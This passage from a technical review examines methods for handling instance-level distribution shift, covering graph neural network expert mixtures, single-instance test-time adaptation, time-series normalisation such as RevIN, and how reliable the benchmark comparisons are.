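The other reason is that accuracy on training data does not reliably show which expert generalises best. Suppose one expert is right on 99 per cent of its training nodes and 70 per cent of new ones, while another is right on 90 and 80 per cent respectively. A gate that learns from the training nodes will favour the first expert, even though the second does better on new nodes. Moscat therefore trains each expert independently and then trains the gate on labelled nodes that the experts have not seen. The gate's training set can also include some of the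 experts' training nodes, after dropping a share of the heterophilic ones, where overfitting is most common.

DiSCO's gate can have this second problem because it learns from losses on the training graphs, where an expert that has memorised a group of graphs looks like the best choice for similar ones. GraphMETRO's gate avoids the problem because it doesn't learn from the experts' losses.

Held-out nodes from the training distribution show which expert generalises to new nodes of the same kind, but the experts' ranking may change at a new university. Data with a shift of its own, such as GOOD's validation parts, would test the gate better, though only if that shift resembles the one in the test data.

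### Diversity that a gate can use

Moscat's approach lets researchers study the experts separately from the gate. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* does this on 14 data sets, using 20 ways of making experts differ. It measures how often exactly one of two experts is right, and the accuracy a perfect gate would reach, where a node counts as correct if any expert classifies it correctly. The more often exactly one expert in a pair was right, the more the pair generally gained from being combined.

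Experts can also disagree because one is worse than the other. On a network of patents, a GNN that uses the direction of links was compared with one that ignores it, and exactly one of them was right on 34.1 per cent of nodes. The better expert was the one that was right on 26.3 per cent of nodes, so a perfect gate would have improved on it by only 7.9 points. Two copies of one GNN with different random starting values disagreed far less, but a perfect gate would still have gained 6.0 points.

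The result for random restarts shows that the perfect-gate score partly measures luck. Any additional model will be right on some nodes that the others get wrong, even if those nodes have nothing in common that a gate could recognise. Deng and colleagues controlled for this by comparing GNNs of different depths with GNNs of one depth and different starting values. The GNNs of different depths covered clearly more nodes, especially on a heterophilic graph, which suggests that varying the depth produces real specialisation.

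The strongest specialisation came from training each expert on its own part of the data. *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* split the training nodes of Amazon-Ratings, a product network, into two halves, trained one expert on each, and tested each expert on the matching half of the test data. Compared with one model trained on both halves, accuracy fell by 10.9 points when the split was random and by 10.1 points when it was based on the number of links, but rose by 18.3 points when it was based on homophily.

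No gate could achieve that gain in practice, because calculating a node's homophily requires its label. Knowing which half a node belongs to also reveals part of the answer, since if most of a node's neighbours share its label, their labels reveal its own. The gate has to estimate homophily from the features and the experts' outputs, so it will lose some of the 18 points. When the number of homophily experts on this data set rose from two to three, the accuracy of a perfect gate went up while the accuracy of the actual combination went down.

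The best combinations of at most three experts improved on the strongest single model by 0.7 to 3.9 per cent. In all these experiments, the training and test nodes came from the same distribution, which is the easiest situation for a gate.

A poor gate does less damage when it has less to decide. In *Adaptive Graph Mixture of Residual Experts*, Chu, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue that simply combining very different GNNs makes training unstable. Their proof is weak because it uses an upper limit on the model's complexity to conclude that training needs at least a certain amount of data. But they report that their alternative, ADaMoRE, trains faster and reaches a lower loss than the plain combination.

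ADaMoRE has two channels, one for links within communities and one for links between them. Within each channel, a gate selects among simple experts that differ mainly in how far across the graph they reach, so a wrong choice still gives an expert similar to the right one. A set of more varied GNNs then adds corrections, with weights that are the same for every node. The blend of the two channels still varies by node, and a mistake there can do as much harm as in any other mixture.

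## Adapting to a single test instance

A gate can only choose among the experts that training has produced. Other methods, developed mostly for images and time series, adjust the model or the input for each instance at test time, using the instance itself as evidence of its shift.

A single instance is not enough to determine which of its features come from the shift and which belong to its content. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a picture that looks like a 9 could be either an upright 9 or an upside-down 6. Assuming that no picture is turned by more than 90 degrees would settle the question. The methods differ mainly in where they get such an assumption.

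### Agreement between altered copies

One option is to list changes that should not affect the label, such as small rotations of a photograph. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, use such a list to adjust a trained classifier to each test image:

1. Make several randomly altered copies of the image.
2. Average the model's predicted class probabilities over the copies.
3. Take one gradient step on all the model's weights to lower the entropy of this average.
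4. Predict the label of the original image with the new weights, then return to the old ones.

Entropy is lowest when one class has all the probability. Suppose there are two classes, and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69. If both predictions were (0.9, 0.1), the average would have an entropy of 0.33. The gradient step therefore pushes the model towards confident predictions that agree across the copies.

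The model's predictions can agree across all the copies and still be wrong, in which case the step makes the model more confident in its mistake. When Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate from one image to the next, the model tended to end up predicting the same label for every image.

The table compares MEMO with other methods on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. ImageNet-C contains artificially corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to classify. The ImageNet-C score is an error measure scaled against a reference model, and the others are error rates in per cent, so lower is better for all three.

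| Method | Images used at once | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| Average over altered copies | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 |
| Single-image normalisation | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 |
| Tent, reset after each batch | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 |
| Tent, updated continually | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 |

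Normalisation layers rescale a network's internal features using averages stored from training. Single-image normalisation mixes the test image's averages into the stored ones with a weight of 1/17. MEMO includes this step, which alone provides 5.3 of its 6.8 points of improvement on ImageNet-C. Tent adjusts the normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the predictions for a batch of test images.

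Batches help most on ImageNet-C, where all images in a batch have the same corruption. The images in ImageNet-A share no such shift, so they are closer to the instance-level case. With a stronger model, a small vision transformer, both batch methods raised the error on ImageNet-A, from 73.9 per cent to 78.3 with batch normalisation and 82.1 with continual Tent. MEMO lowered it to 69.8, but simply averaging the predictions over altered copies of each image did slightly better, at 68.9. With this model, MEMO beat the batch methods on ImageNet-C too, so the advantage of a batch also depends on the architecture.

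MEMO is slow. It took 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four, compared with 0.03 seconds for single-image normalisation. Making the copies takes most of that time. Newer methods avoid repeated fine-tuning by training a second network to produce the adjusted parameters.

### Parameters generated from the input

In *Learning to Generalize across Domains on Single Test Samples*, Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2022) treat every test image as its own environment. Their feature extractor stays fixed, while a second network generates the final classifier from the average features of each class in the training data and the features of the test image. Adapting to an image takes one forward pass and no gradient steps.

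Training repeatedly holds out one of the training environments and gives the generator a single image from it. The generator must produce a classifier that labels the image correctly. A penalty also pulls this classifier towards the one generated from the held-out environment's class averages. The method thus assumes that new shifts will resemble the differences between training environments.

Xiao and colleagues confirmed that these differences matter in an experiment on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy was 84.2 per cent when the held-out groups were real environments, 83.1 when they were clusters of images, and 82.1 when they were random groups. A version that ignored the test image reached 82.2 per cent, so practising on random groups, which have no real shift between them, brought no benefit.

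However, the test image itself may contribute little. The version that ignored it also lacked an extra classification loss. Without that loss, the full method reached only 82.6 per cent, less than half a point above the version that ignored the image.

Ambekar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GeneralizeFormer*, extend the idea to more layers. For each batch of test images, their method works as follows:

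1. The trained model computes the images' features and the gradient of the prediction entropy at each layer.
2. A transformer receives these features and gradients, together with the trained parameters.
3. It outputs a new classifier and new scales and offsets for all the normalisation layers.
4. The model makes its predictions with the new parameters, then starts again from the original ones for the next batch.

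GeneralizeFormer normally adapts to each batch rather than each instance, because all 20 images in a default batch share the generated parameters. Ambekar and colleagues also tested other batch sizes on PACS. ERM, without any adaptation, reached 79.6 per cent.

| Images per batch | Tent | Xiao and colleagues | GeneralizeFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| 16 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
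| 64 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| 128 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 86.2 |

With one image, Tent is much worse than no adaptation, while the two generators already have most of their advantage over ERM. The 2022 method is still slightly better than GeneralizeFormer here. GeneralizeFormer's main result, 85.5 per cent with batches of 20, is hard to reconcile with its 83.8 per cent for 16 images and 85.3 per cent for 64, because it is higher than both.

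Some of the gain over ERM may also come from how GeneralizeFormer trains the model, since no experiment removes all information about the test images. Removing the image features lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 82.7 per cent, but the gradients still depended on the test images. When the gradients came from MEMO's loss instead of ordinary entropy, accuracy was 82.5 per cent.

GeneralizeFormer processed the PACS test images in 20 seconds. Tent took 3 minutes 16 seconds, or 33 seconds when it changed only the normalisation layers. GeneralizeFormer needs one backward pass per batch to compute the gradients, although the paper describes the method as free of backpropagation through the main model. Adapting to each image separately would require a backward pass and a run of the transformer every time, so it would probably take longer than 20 seconds.

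### Weights from related environments

Information about an instance's origin can provide evidence that the input lacks. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, introduce D³G, which trains one predictor f_d for each training environment d on top of a shared feature extractor. For an instance from a new environment t, the prediction is

Σ_d a_dt · f_d(x) / Σ_d a_dt,

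where a_dt measures how closely environments d and t are related. Suppose three countries' predictors give a satellite image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of showing housing. If their relations to the new country are 3, 1 and 0, the result is 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a plain average.

The relations combine a fixed measure, such as geographical distance, with a similarity that a small network learns from the same metadata. An additional loss penalises errors that the weighted average of the other environments' predictors makes on each training example. D³G therefore assumes that environments with similar metadata need similar predictors.

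The paper's bound on the extra error in a new environment is, up to constants,

B + √(C / (n · N · B^r)).

Here N is the number of training environments, n is the number of examples in the smallest one, r is the number of dimensions of the metadata, and C measures the complexity of the predictors. B is the distance within which two environments count as related. A larger B includes more environments but less similar ones. With 100 environments and B = 0.1, N · B^r is 10 for one-dimensional metadata but only 1 for two dimensions, so metadata with more dimensions require many more environments.

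The next table shows the effect of the weights. The land-use scores are percentage accuracies in the worst region for satellite images from Asian countries. The binding scores measure how well the model ranks molecules that bind to proteins absent from training. All versions, including ERM, had access to the metadata.

| Version | Land use | Protein binding |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.1 | 74.1 |
| Separate predictors, equal weights | 26.9 | 76.2 |
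| Fixed relations | 27.4 | 77.7 |
| Learned relations | 21.2 | 77.1 |
| Fixed and learned relations | 28.1 | 78.7 |

On the protein data, about half the gain comes from having separate predictors and the rest from weighting them. The land-use results are less certain because ERM's score has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Learned relations alone did worse than equal weights there, which Yao and colleagues attribute to relations being hard to learn without initial guidance.

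D³G's weights depend on the environment's metadata and not on x, so two molecules tested on the same new protein get the same weights, even if one is far more unusual than the other. D³G can respond to instance-level shifts only if each instance has its own metadata. In an artificial test, it also did poorly in new environments with no training environment nearby.

### Earlier inputs as context

When metadata are missing, other inputs from the same source may reveal the environment. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to use these inputs through in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). In each training step, ICRM draws a sequence of examples from one environment, and the transformer learns to predict each label from the current input and all earlier inputs, without seeing the earlier labels. At test time, the context grows as inputs arrive, and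 the model's weights do not change.

Gupta and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, as the context grows, ICRM's predictions approach those of the best model for the environment. Without any context, ICRM should behave like ERM on the kinds of input seen in training. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent for new environments.

| Data set | Environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs |
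|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | writers of letters and digits | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | angles of rotation | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | image corruptions | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The results on FEMNIST match the theory. A character may be ambiguous until the model has seen more of the same person's handwriting, and 25 earlier characters provide most of the benefit. When training sequences mixed several writers, accuracy with 100 inputs was only 80.9 per cent.

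On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, ICRM beat ERM by 23 points without any context at test time, and adding context slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on sequences from mixed hospitals worked equally well. The improvement therefore cannot come from inferring the test hospital. The architecture alone does not explain it either, since the same transformer trained without context scored 50.1 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context leads the network to learn better features.

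Environments that are more alike take more inputs to tell apart. Müller and colleagues found this for environments with closer averages in an artificial data set. Suppose two equally likely environments produce normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages differ by 1, guessing the environment from one input fails 31 per cent of the time, while guessing from 25 inputs fails 0.6 per cent of the time. If the averages differ by only 0.2, guessing from 25 inputs still fails 31 per cent of the time.

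Context helps only if earlier inputs have shifts related to the current input's shift. A transformer can give more weight to relevant earlier inputs, and Gupta and colleagues show examples in which it gives most weight to similar characters. This might help if a stream contains a few instances with the same shift, but in their tests the whole context came from one environment.

### Normalising each window of a time series

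In time-series forecasting, an instance is a window of past values that a model uses to predict the next ones. Windows can differ in level and scale, for example because electricity use is ten times higher in one building than in another or rises over the years. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), introduced in 2022, removes each window's level and scale before the forecast and restores them afterwards.

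Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write it as

x̃ = α · (x − μ_x)/σ_x + β and ŷ = σ_x · (f(x̃) − β)/α + μ_x,

where μ_x and σ_x are the mean and standard deviation of the window x, f is the forecasting model, and α and β are learned numbers shared by all windows. With α = 1 and β = 0, the window (100, 110, 120) has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10, so it becomes (−1, 0, 1). If the model predicts 2, the forecast is 2 × 10 + 110 = 130. The window (5, 6, 7) also becomes (−1, 0, 1), and the same output gives a forecast of 8.

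RevIN needs only one window and almost no computation. It assumes that level and scale are part of the shift, while the shape of the curve determines what happens next.

This fails when the level carries part of the signal. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal that saturates. Suppose a reading cannot exceed 125, so (100, 110, 120) is followed by 125, whereas (40, 50, 60) is followed by 70. Both windows normalise to (−1, 0, 1), but the correct outputs are 1.5 and 2. If the windows are equally common, the output with the lowest mean squared error is 1.75. The forecasts are then 127.5, which is impossible, and 67.5. A model given the original values could predict both correctly.

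The experiments compared RevIN with normalising all data by the same mean and standard deviation. On new users and later dates, with windows of 168 steps and forecasts of 24, RevIN reduced the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.59 on electricity data and from 2.35 to 1.30 on solar power data. But on road traffic data, which varies little between sensors and periods, it raised the error by 12 to 18 per cent, depending on the window and forecast lengths. Removing α and β made almost no difference.

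Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, report the opposite result for electricity. Adding RevIN to a simple linear model raised its error on 96-step forecasts from 13.3 to 104.0. They blame extreme values, which distort the mean. In the window (9, 10, 11, 10, 1010), for example, one faulty reading raises the mean from 10 to 210, and RevIN adds 210 back to the forecast. Using the median and a matching measure of spread instead lowered the error to 12.9.

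Differences in data cleaning may explain part of the contradiction. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows and users with many missing readings, which appear as zeros in the data. Fu and Yang measure outliers by dividing the standard deviation by the median distance from the median, and this ratio averages about 500 million on their electricity data. Such a large average suggests that at least half of the readings in some windows are identical, as they would be if many were missing.

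Fu and Yang also tried to choose the normalisation automatically. Their rule selects RevIN for data sets with frequent abrupt changes and the median version for the rest. It performed badly overall. The electricity data have the highest possible score for abrupt changes, so the rule selects RevIN for them, even though RevIN fails on those data.

### Successors and shifts within a window

Several methods are designed to keep the benefits of RevIN without losing the level. Dish-TS (2023) learns one level and scale for the input and another for the forecast. The network that sets the forecast's level takes the original window as input, so it could in principle learn the ceiling of 125, but it needs careful regularisation. Non-stationary Transformers (2022) feed the removed statistics back into the model's attention layers, which limits the solution to one type of architecture.

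Berthelier and colleagues added a separate output correction for each group of users. The correction reduced the error by 15 per cent on artificial data in which the level always changed by a fixed amount relative to the window's spread. It did not work on real data, where the change varied over time even for a single user. *NoRIN* (2026) replaces RevIN's linear formula with a non-linear one that can also change the shape of the distribution of values, for example by reducing skewness. None of these methods has displaced RevIN, and Berthelier and colleagues conclude that no efficient, lightweight alternative exists yet.

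The distribution can also shift within a single window. In (10, 12, 14, 50, 52, 54), the overall mean of 32 is far from the values in both halves. SAN, from 2023, normalises each slice separately, so both halves become (−1, 0, 1). It also learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of future slices, so it can use the jump in the mean from 12 to 52 as well as remove it.

*Learning Pattern-Specific Experts for Time Series Forecasting Under Patch-level Distribution Shift* (2024) uses different experts for patches (short stretches) of a series that follow different patterns. On traffic data, it reports an error 15 to 21 per cent below the average of eight other methods, but the best of the eight was almost as good, with an error of 0.428 against the new method's 0.427 for forecasts of 96 steps. On records of influenza-like illness, the new method's error was 9 to 16 per cent below that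 of the best alternative, which is better evidence that separate experts can help when the pattern changes within a series.

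## What the benchmarks measure and how the results hold up

Most tests of the graph methods use GOOD, which splits training and test data by a group attribute such as university or sentence length. Papers usually report one average score over all the shifted test data. That average combines the effect of the shift all instances share with the effect of the differences between instances.

### Group attributes and averages

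A group split can still contain instance-level shifts. For example, sentences in the shifted part of SST2 range from 15 to 56 words, so some are much further from the short training sentences than others. Average accuracy doesn't show how performance varies with length. If half the test sentences have about 15 words and half about 50, a model that gets 90 per cent of the shorter ones and 70 per cent of the longer ones right has the same average as a model that gets 80 per cent of both right. Sentence length is easy to measure, so papers could report accuracy by length, but the GraphMETRO and DiSCO papers report only the average.

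Yu and colleagues point out that benchmarks with new domains usually report average performance, while those for subpopulation shift emphasise performance on the worst group. They also doubt that splitting data by predefined attributes imitates real shifts well, because a different split of the same data may produce a larger and harder shift.

A higher average may also come from something unrelated to instance-level shifts, such as model size, training on altered graphs, or tuning. Sun and colleagues increased the number of DiSCO's experts from eight to 32, which quadrupled its parameters to about 84 million on Twitter and SST2. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on Twitter and rose by 0.2 points on SST2, so adding experts does not improve the model indefinitely. But they did not compare eight experts with a single network of the same total size. GraphMETRO's experiments on real data do not separate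 the effect of training on altered graphs from the effect of its experts.

### Tuning on shifted validation data

*Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* describes GOOD's protocol, in which researchers choose the model that scores best on a shifted validation set and then score it on the test set. In SST2, the validation sentences are longer than the training sentences but shorter than the test sentences. Researchers can therefore use the validation labels to see which settings keep working as sentences get longer.

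WebKB seems to reveal even more about the test university. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) reports that WebKB has only 617 pages and 1,138 links. In the standard version, 183 pages come from Cornell, 183 from Texas and 251 from Wisconsin, so the 126 test pages cannot be a whole university. If the training set has no pages from the test university, the rest of that university's pages must be in the validation set, and choosing settings on them means using labels from the test university.

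The benefit of choosing a method's settings by validation score grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose scores are normally distributed across settings, test scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and their correlation with validation scores is 0.8. Choosing the setting with the best validation score then raises the expected test score over a random setting by 0.7 points with three settings and 1.2 points with ten.

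Researchers do not tune every method equally. For WebKB, Gui and colleagues tried three strengths of IRM's penalty and list no tuned setting for ERM. Sun and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings for DiSCO on each data set but ran the other methods with their official settings. Unequal tuning could explain DiSCO's lead over the next best method, which was 0.3 points on Twitter and 0.5 on SST2. The bias may be smaller than in the example, because official settings have often been tuned too.

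"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", which introduced the standard image benchmark DomainBed, recommends choosing settings on unshifted validation data and giving every method the same automatic random search. However, unshifted data reward spurious features. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the unshifted labels better than shape does, so this procedure would select a model that relies on colour.

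Shifted validation data also mainly show the part of the shift that instances share. Longer validation sentences help to find settings that work for long sentences in general, but they may not help with how long sentences differ from one another. The protocol may therefore favour methods that handle the shared part well.

### GraphMETRO and CaNet in other teams' hands

Sun and colleagues reran GraphMETRO on six GOOD tests. The HIV scores are ranking scores and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

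| Test | ERM | GraphMETRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 58.56 | 56.97 | −1.59 |
| SST2 | 80.23 | 81.96 | +1.73 |
| HIV, new scaffolds | 69.89 | 66.06 | −3.83 |
| HIV, new sizes | 58.12 | 66.24 | +8.12 |
| Motif, new base graphs | 64.32 | 67.33 | +3.01 |
| Motif, new sizes | 54.29 | 61.43 | +7.14 |

GraphMETRO's results on Twitter and SST2 hold up, with scores close to the original 57.24 and 81.87. But on Twitter it now trails ERM, because ERM scored 2.1 points higher than in Wu and colleagues' paper. That increase is larger than GraphMETRO's original gain over ERM on either data set. ERM's score on Motif with new base graphs also varies, from 64.3 in Sun and colleagues' paper to 68.7 in *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift*. Comparing a new method with a baseline score copied from another paper is therefore risky when the gain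 is only a point or two.

With five runs per method, a t-test gives p-values below 0.01 for the gains on SST2 and on HIV with new sizes, and about 0.1 for the loss on HIV with new scaffolds. The HIV results only partly fit the earlier concern about altering molecules. Dropping atoms or sampling subgraphs may be good practice for the size split, which tests on small molecules, even if some of the altered molecules have the wrong label. However, these transformations do not systematically produce new scaffolds. This explanation assumes that Sun and colleagues kept the standard transformations, which their paper does not specify.

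Neither their rerun nor the one by Guo and colleagues includes WebKB, where GraphMETRO's original gain was largest. Lu and colleagues did rerun EERM and CaNet there. EERM, the best alternative in GraphMETRO's original comparison at 24.6 per cent, reached only 16.2 per cent. CaNet reached 15.6 per cent with one type of GNN and 23.9 per cent with another, where the standard deviation was 15.2 points, or about 19 of the 126 test pages. Scores on WebKB depend heavily on the network and the run, so GraphMETRO's 41.1 per cent needs a rerun more than any of its other results.

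CaNet did much better on CBAS, another of Lu and colleagues' tests, which uses an artificial graph with coloured nodes. It reached 81.0 per cent under a covariate shift, compared with 40.5 for EERM. On two splits of a citation network, it led by 0.5 and 2.7 points.

### Tests that group nodes by degree or similarity

Guo and colleagues, who developed STEM-GNN, split the nodes of three graphs by each node's properties instead of by origin. In one test they sorted nodes by degree, the number of links each node has. The lowest and highest 15 per cent formed two shifted groups, and the rest supplied the training, validation and unshifted test nodes. In another they sorted nodes by the average similarity between a node's features and those of its neighbours, as a proxy for homophily. They chose models on unshifted validation data, which avoids the problem with GOOD's protocol.

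A split by node degree comes closer to an instance-level test than a split by university does. Degree belongs to a single node, so two linked pages from the same university can fall into different buckets. The scores for each bucket show which nodes a model handles badly. But all nodes in the low bucket differ from the training nodes in the same direction, so the test does not mix several kinds of shift. Nodes with few links also give a GNN less information, so even a model trained on such nodes might do worse on them. Comparing each model with one trained on the bucket being tested would give a fair measure of the damage from the shift.

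The next table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over Cora, PubMed and WikiCS. The two "overall" columns are the paper's averages, which include the unshifted test nodes. GFT is a pretrained graph model, MARIO trains by comparing altered views of a graph, and TFEGNN combines several filters to suit both homophilic and heterophilic nodes.

| Method | Degree, overall | Low degree | High degree | Similarity, overall | Low similarity | High similarity |
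|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaNet | 84.09 | 80.3 | 86.4 | 84.22 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| GraphMETRO | 83.04 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.61 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| MARIO | 83.28 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 84.40 | 81.3 | 86.3 |
| GFT | 85.23 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 86.36 | 81.1 | 90.8 |
| TFEGNN | 85.12 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 85.70 | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| STEM-GNN | 86.19 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 87.20 | 82.4 | 91.3 |

Overall, CaNet leads GraphMETRO by 1.1 points on degree but trails it by 0.4 on similarity. In the two low buckets, they differ by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the choice between a fixed list of shifts and unnamed environments seems to matter little for the harder nodes.

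STEM-GNN has the best overall averages, but TFEGNN is best in both low buckets. Much of STEM-GNN's lead comes from nodes that closely resemble their neighbours. It classifies 91.3 per cent of these correctly, compared with 87.9 per cent of the unshifted nodes, so this bucket is easier than the training distribution despite being out of distribution. GFT does almost as well on these nodes, which suggests that pretraining explains more of the advantage than the experts do.

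Guo and colleagues also compared the methods on three scores at once: accuracy on unshifted nodes, accuracy on the worst shifted bucket, and accuracy on unshifted nodes with some features masked. The shifted buckets here are three equal groups that together contain the 30 per cent of nodes least similar to their neighbours.

| Method | Worst bucket, Cora | Worst bucket, PubMed | Worst bucket, WikiCS | Three-way average, Cora | Three-way average, PubMed | Three-way average, WikiCS |
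|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaNet | 75.20 | 85.88 | 79.86 | 80.45 | 86.80 | 81.36 |
| GraphMETRO | 79.11 | 84.30 | 76.94 | 81.91 | 85.10 | 79.08 |
| MARIO | 78.27 | 84.13 | 77.28 | 81.59 | 84.61 | 80.58 |
| GFT | 76.47 | 84.60 | 78.46 | 82.40 | 86.26 | 82.10 |
| TFEGNN | 77.07 | 85.12 | 80.84 | 81.47 | 86.71 | 82.32 |
| STEM-GNN | 78.45 | 84.77 | 79.02 | 83.88 | 87.06 | 82.83 |

STEM-GNN has the best three-way average on all three graphs, but on the worst bucket GraphMETRO leads on Cora, CaNet on PubMed and TFEGNN on WikiCS. GraphMETRO's lead is within the variation between runs, while the leads of CaNet (1.1 points over STEM-GNN) and TFEGNN (1.8 points) exceed it. The three-way average favours STEM-GNN because two of the average's three parts use unshifted nodes. The average suits someone who cares equally about ordinary accuracy, shifts and missing features, but it is a poor guide to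 which method handles shifts best.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

None of these tests includes an ordinary GNN, so they do not show whether CaNet, GraphMETRO or STEM-GNN improves on ERM in the shifted buckets. Guo and colleagues do compare them on the standard splits, in per cent:

| Method | Cora | PubMed | WikiCS | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCN | 75.65 | 75.61 | 75.28 | 71.40 |
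| CaNet | 76.41 | 75.33 | 78.88 | 66.70 |
| GraphMETRO | 75.69 | 75.24 | 74.59 | 67.27 |
| STEM-GNN | 79.53 | 77.84 | 80.11 | 72.31 |

GraphMETRO beats the GCN on only one of the three smaller graphs, Cora, and by a negligible 0.04 points. On Arxiv, both GraphMETRO and CaNet are more than four points worse than the GCN. The test papers in the official Arxiv split are later than the training papers, so this comparison involves a shift over time, although Guo and colleagues list it under clean data. In the original CaNet experiments, which trained on papers from before 2011, CaNet beat a GCN by about ten points on the latest papers. The official split has a much shorter gap between training and test papers. CaNet may therefore need a larger shift to outperform the GCN, or its settings may not suit the official split.

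ERM also does well in broader comparisons. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes an empirical study of eight graph data sets with different kinds of shift. Most algorithms for generalising to new domains did not improve performance on shifted data, and the best results came from combining a strong GNN with robust augmentation. This supports the suspicion that some gains attributed to invariance or experts come from the network and the augmented training graphs.

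*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) compares methods on ZINC, a dataset in GOOD where the model predicts a number for each molecule. All the methods use the same architecture and hyperparameters. The table gives prediction errors on shifted data, so lower is better.

| Shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, covariate | 0.166 | 0.231 |
| Scaffold, concept | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Size, covariate | 0.233 | 0.584 |
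| Size, concept | 0.141 | 0.134 |

IRM performs much worse under both covariate shifts and slightly better under one concept shift. In theory, IRM should have no advantage under a covariate shift, but the shared hyperparameters may partly explain why it does so much worse, since a penalty that is too strong for a data set can ruin training. Equal settings therefore do not guarantee a fair comparison, and neither does unequal tuning.

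Most comparisons also come from teams whose own method is among those compared. GraphMETRO, DiSCO and STEM-GNN each have the best average in the paper that introduced them. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) also reports the best average for its own method, CIA-LRA, with gains of 2.4 and 3.2 per cent over the best alternatives, including CaNet, on two types of GNN. A paper whose new method does not beat the alternatives is hard to publish, so these rankings are weak evidence unless another team reproduces them.

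*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026), which shares some authors with the STEM-GNN paper, trains 12 methods on nodes with many links in six graphs and tests them on nodes with few. It also tests shifts over time, new molecular scaffolds and new entities in knowledge graphs. The methods behaved differently under different shifts, which is a reason to report a separate score for each kind. The paper scores the node tests by how far accuracy drops from unshifted to shifted nodes. This can mislead, because a model that falls from 90 to 80 per cent has a larger drop than one that falls from 70 to 65 but is still more accurate on the shifted nodes.

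### A matched test of instance-level shift

A more decisive experiment would keep the overall mix of shifts fixed and change only how the shifts are distributed across pages. Suppose there are four universities and four kinds of shift: none, missing links, noisy features, and both changes together. In the group version, each university gets a different shift, which applies to all its pages. In the instance version, each shift applies to a quarter of the pages at every university. Running each version four times and rotating the shifts would put every page through each shift exactly once per version.

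If each page were a separate input, any fixed model that processes inputs one at a time would get the same average result in both versions, because it would receive the same inputs. The comparison is informative when nodes are linked, or when a method uses a batch or earlier inputs as context. In the instance version, a neighbour has the same shift as the node about a quarter of the time, so a node with four neighbours shares its shift with all of them only about once in 256 cases. In the group version, a node always shares its shift with all its neighbours, as long as links stay within a university.

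For separate graphs such as molecules, the assignment has to vary in the training data instead. In the earlier example, where a template word is less reliable on one kind of page, V-REx can detect the problem if each university has only one kind of page, but not if every university has equal numbers of both. Training on each version and testing on the same new mixture would show which methods depend on the groups.

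The test also needs several controls. One is a single network with as many parameters as the mixture of experts, trained on the same altered data. Another is a version of the mixture that gives each expert the same weight on every instance. A third is an oracle gate, which receives the true shift of each instance and uses the expert weights that work best for that shift on separate labelled data. The oracle gate should not receive the test labels, because it could then choose weights that give the right answer by luck.

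If fixed weights give 74 per cent accuracy, the learned gate 77 and the oracle 80, the learned gate achieves half the possible gain. If the oracle does no better than fixed weights, a gate has nothing to gain by weighting these experts differently for each input. The oracle is only an approximate upper bound, because a learned gate could also use information in the input other than the kind of shift.

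If the mixture beats the single network by three points in both versions, its advantage does not depend on whether neighbouring nodes have different shifts. A lead of three points in the group version and six in the instance version would be good evidence that the mixture handles different shifts among neighbours better. At least one kind of shift should be absent from training, because otherwise GraphMETRO could do well by recognising transformations it was trained on. Settings should be chosen on unshifted validation data, with the same number of tries for every method.

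Scoring each type of shift separately requires a large test set. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, a standard error of two percentage points requires 400 independent instances per type, or 6,400 for 16 types. Tests on linked nodes need more instances because the nodes are not independent. SST2 has enough shifted sentences for such a test, but WebKB's 126 test pages would provide only about eight per type, giving a standard error of 14 points. Wu and colleagues' published library of 11 transformations could generate most of the shifts.
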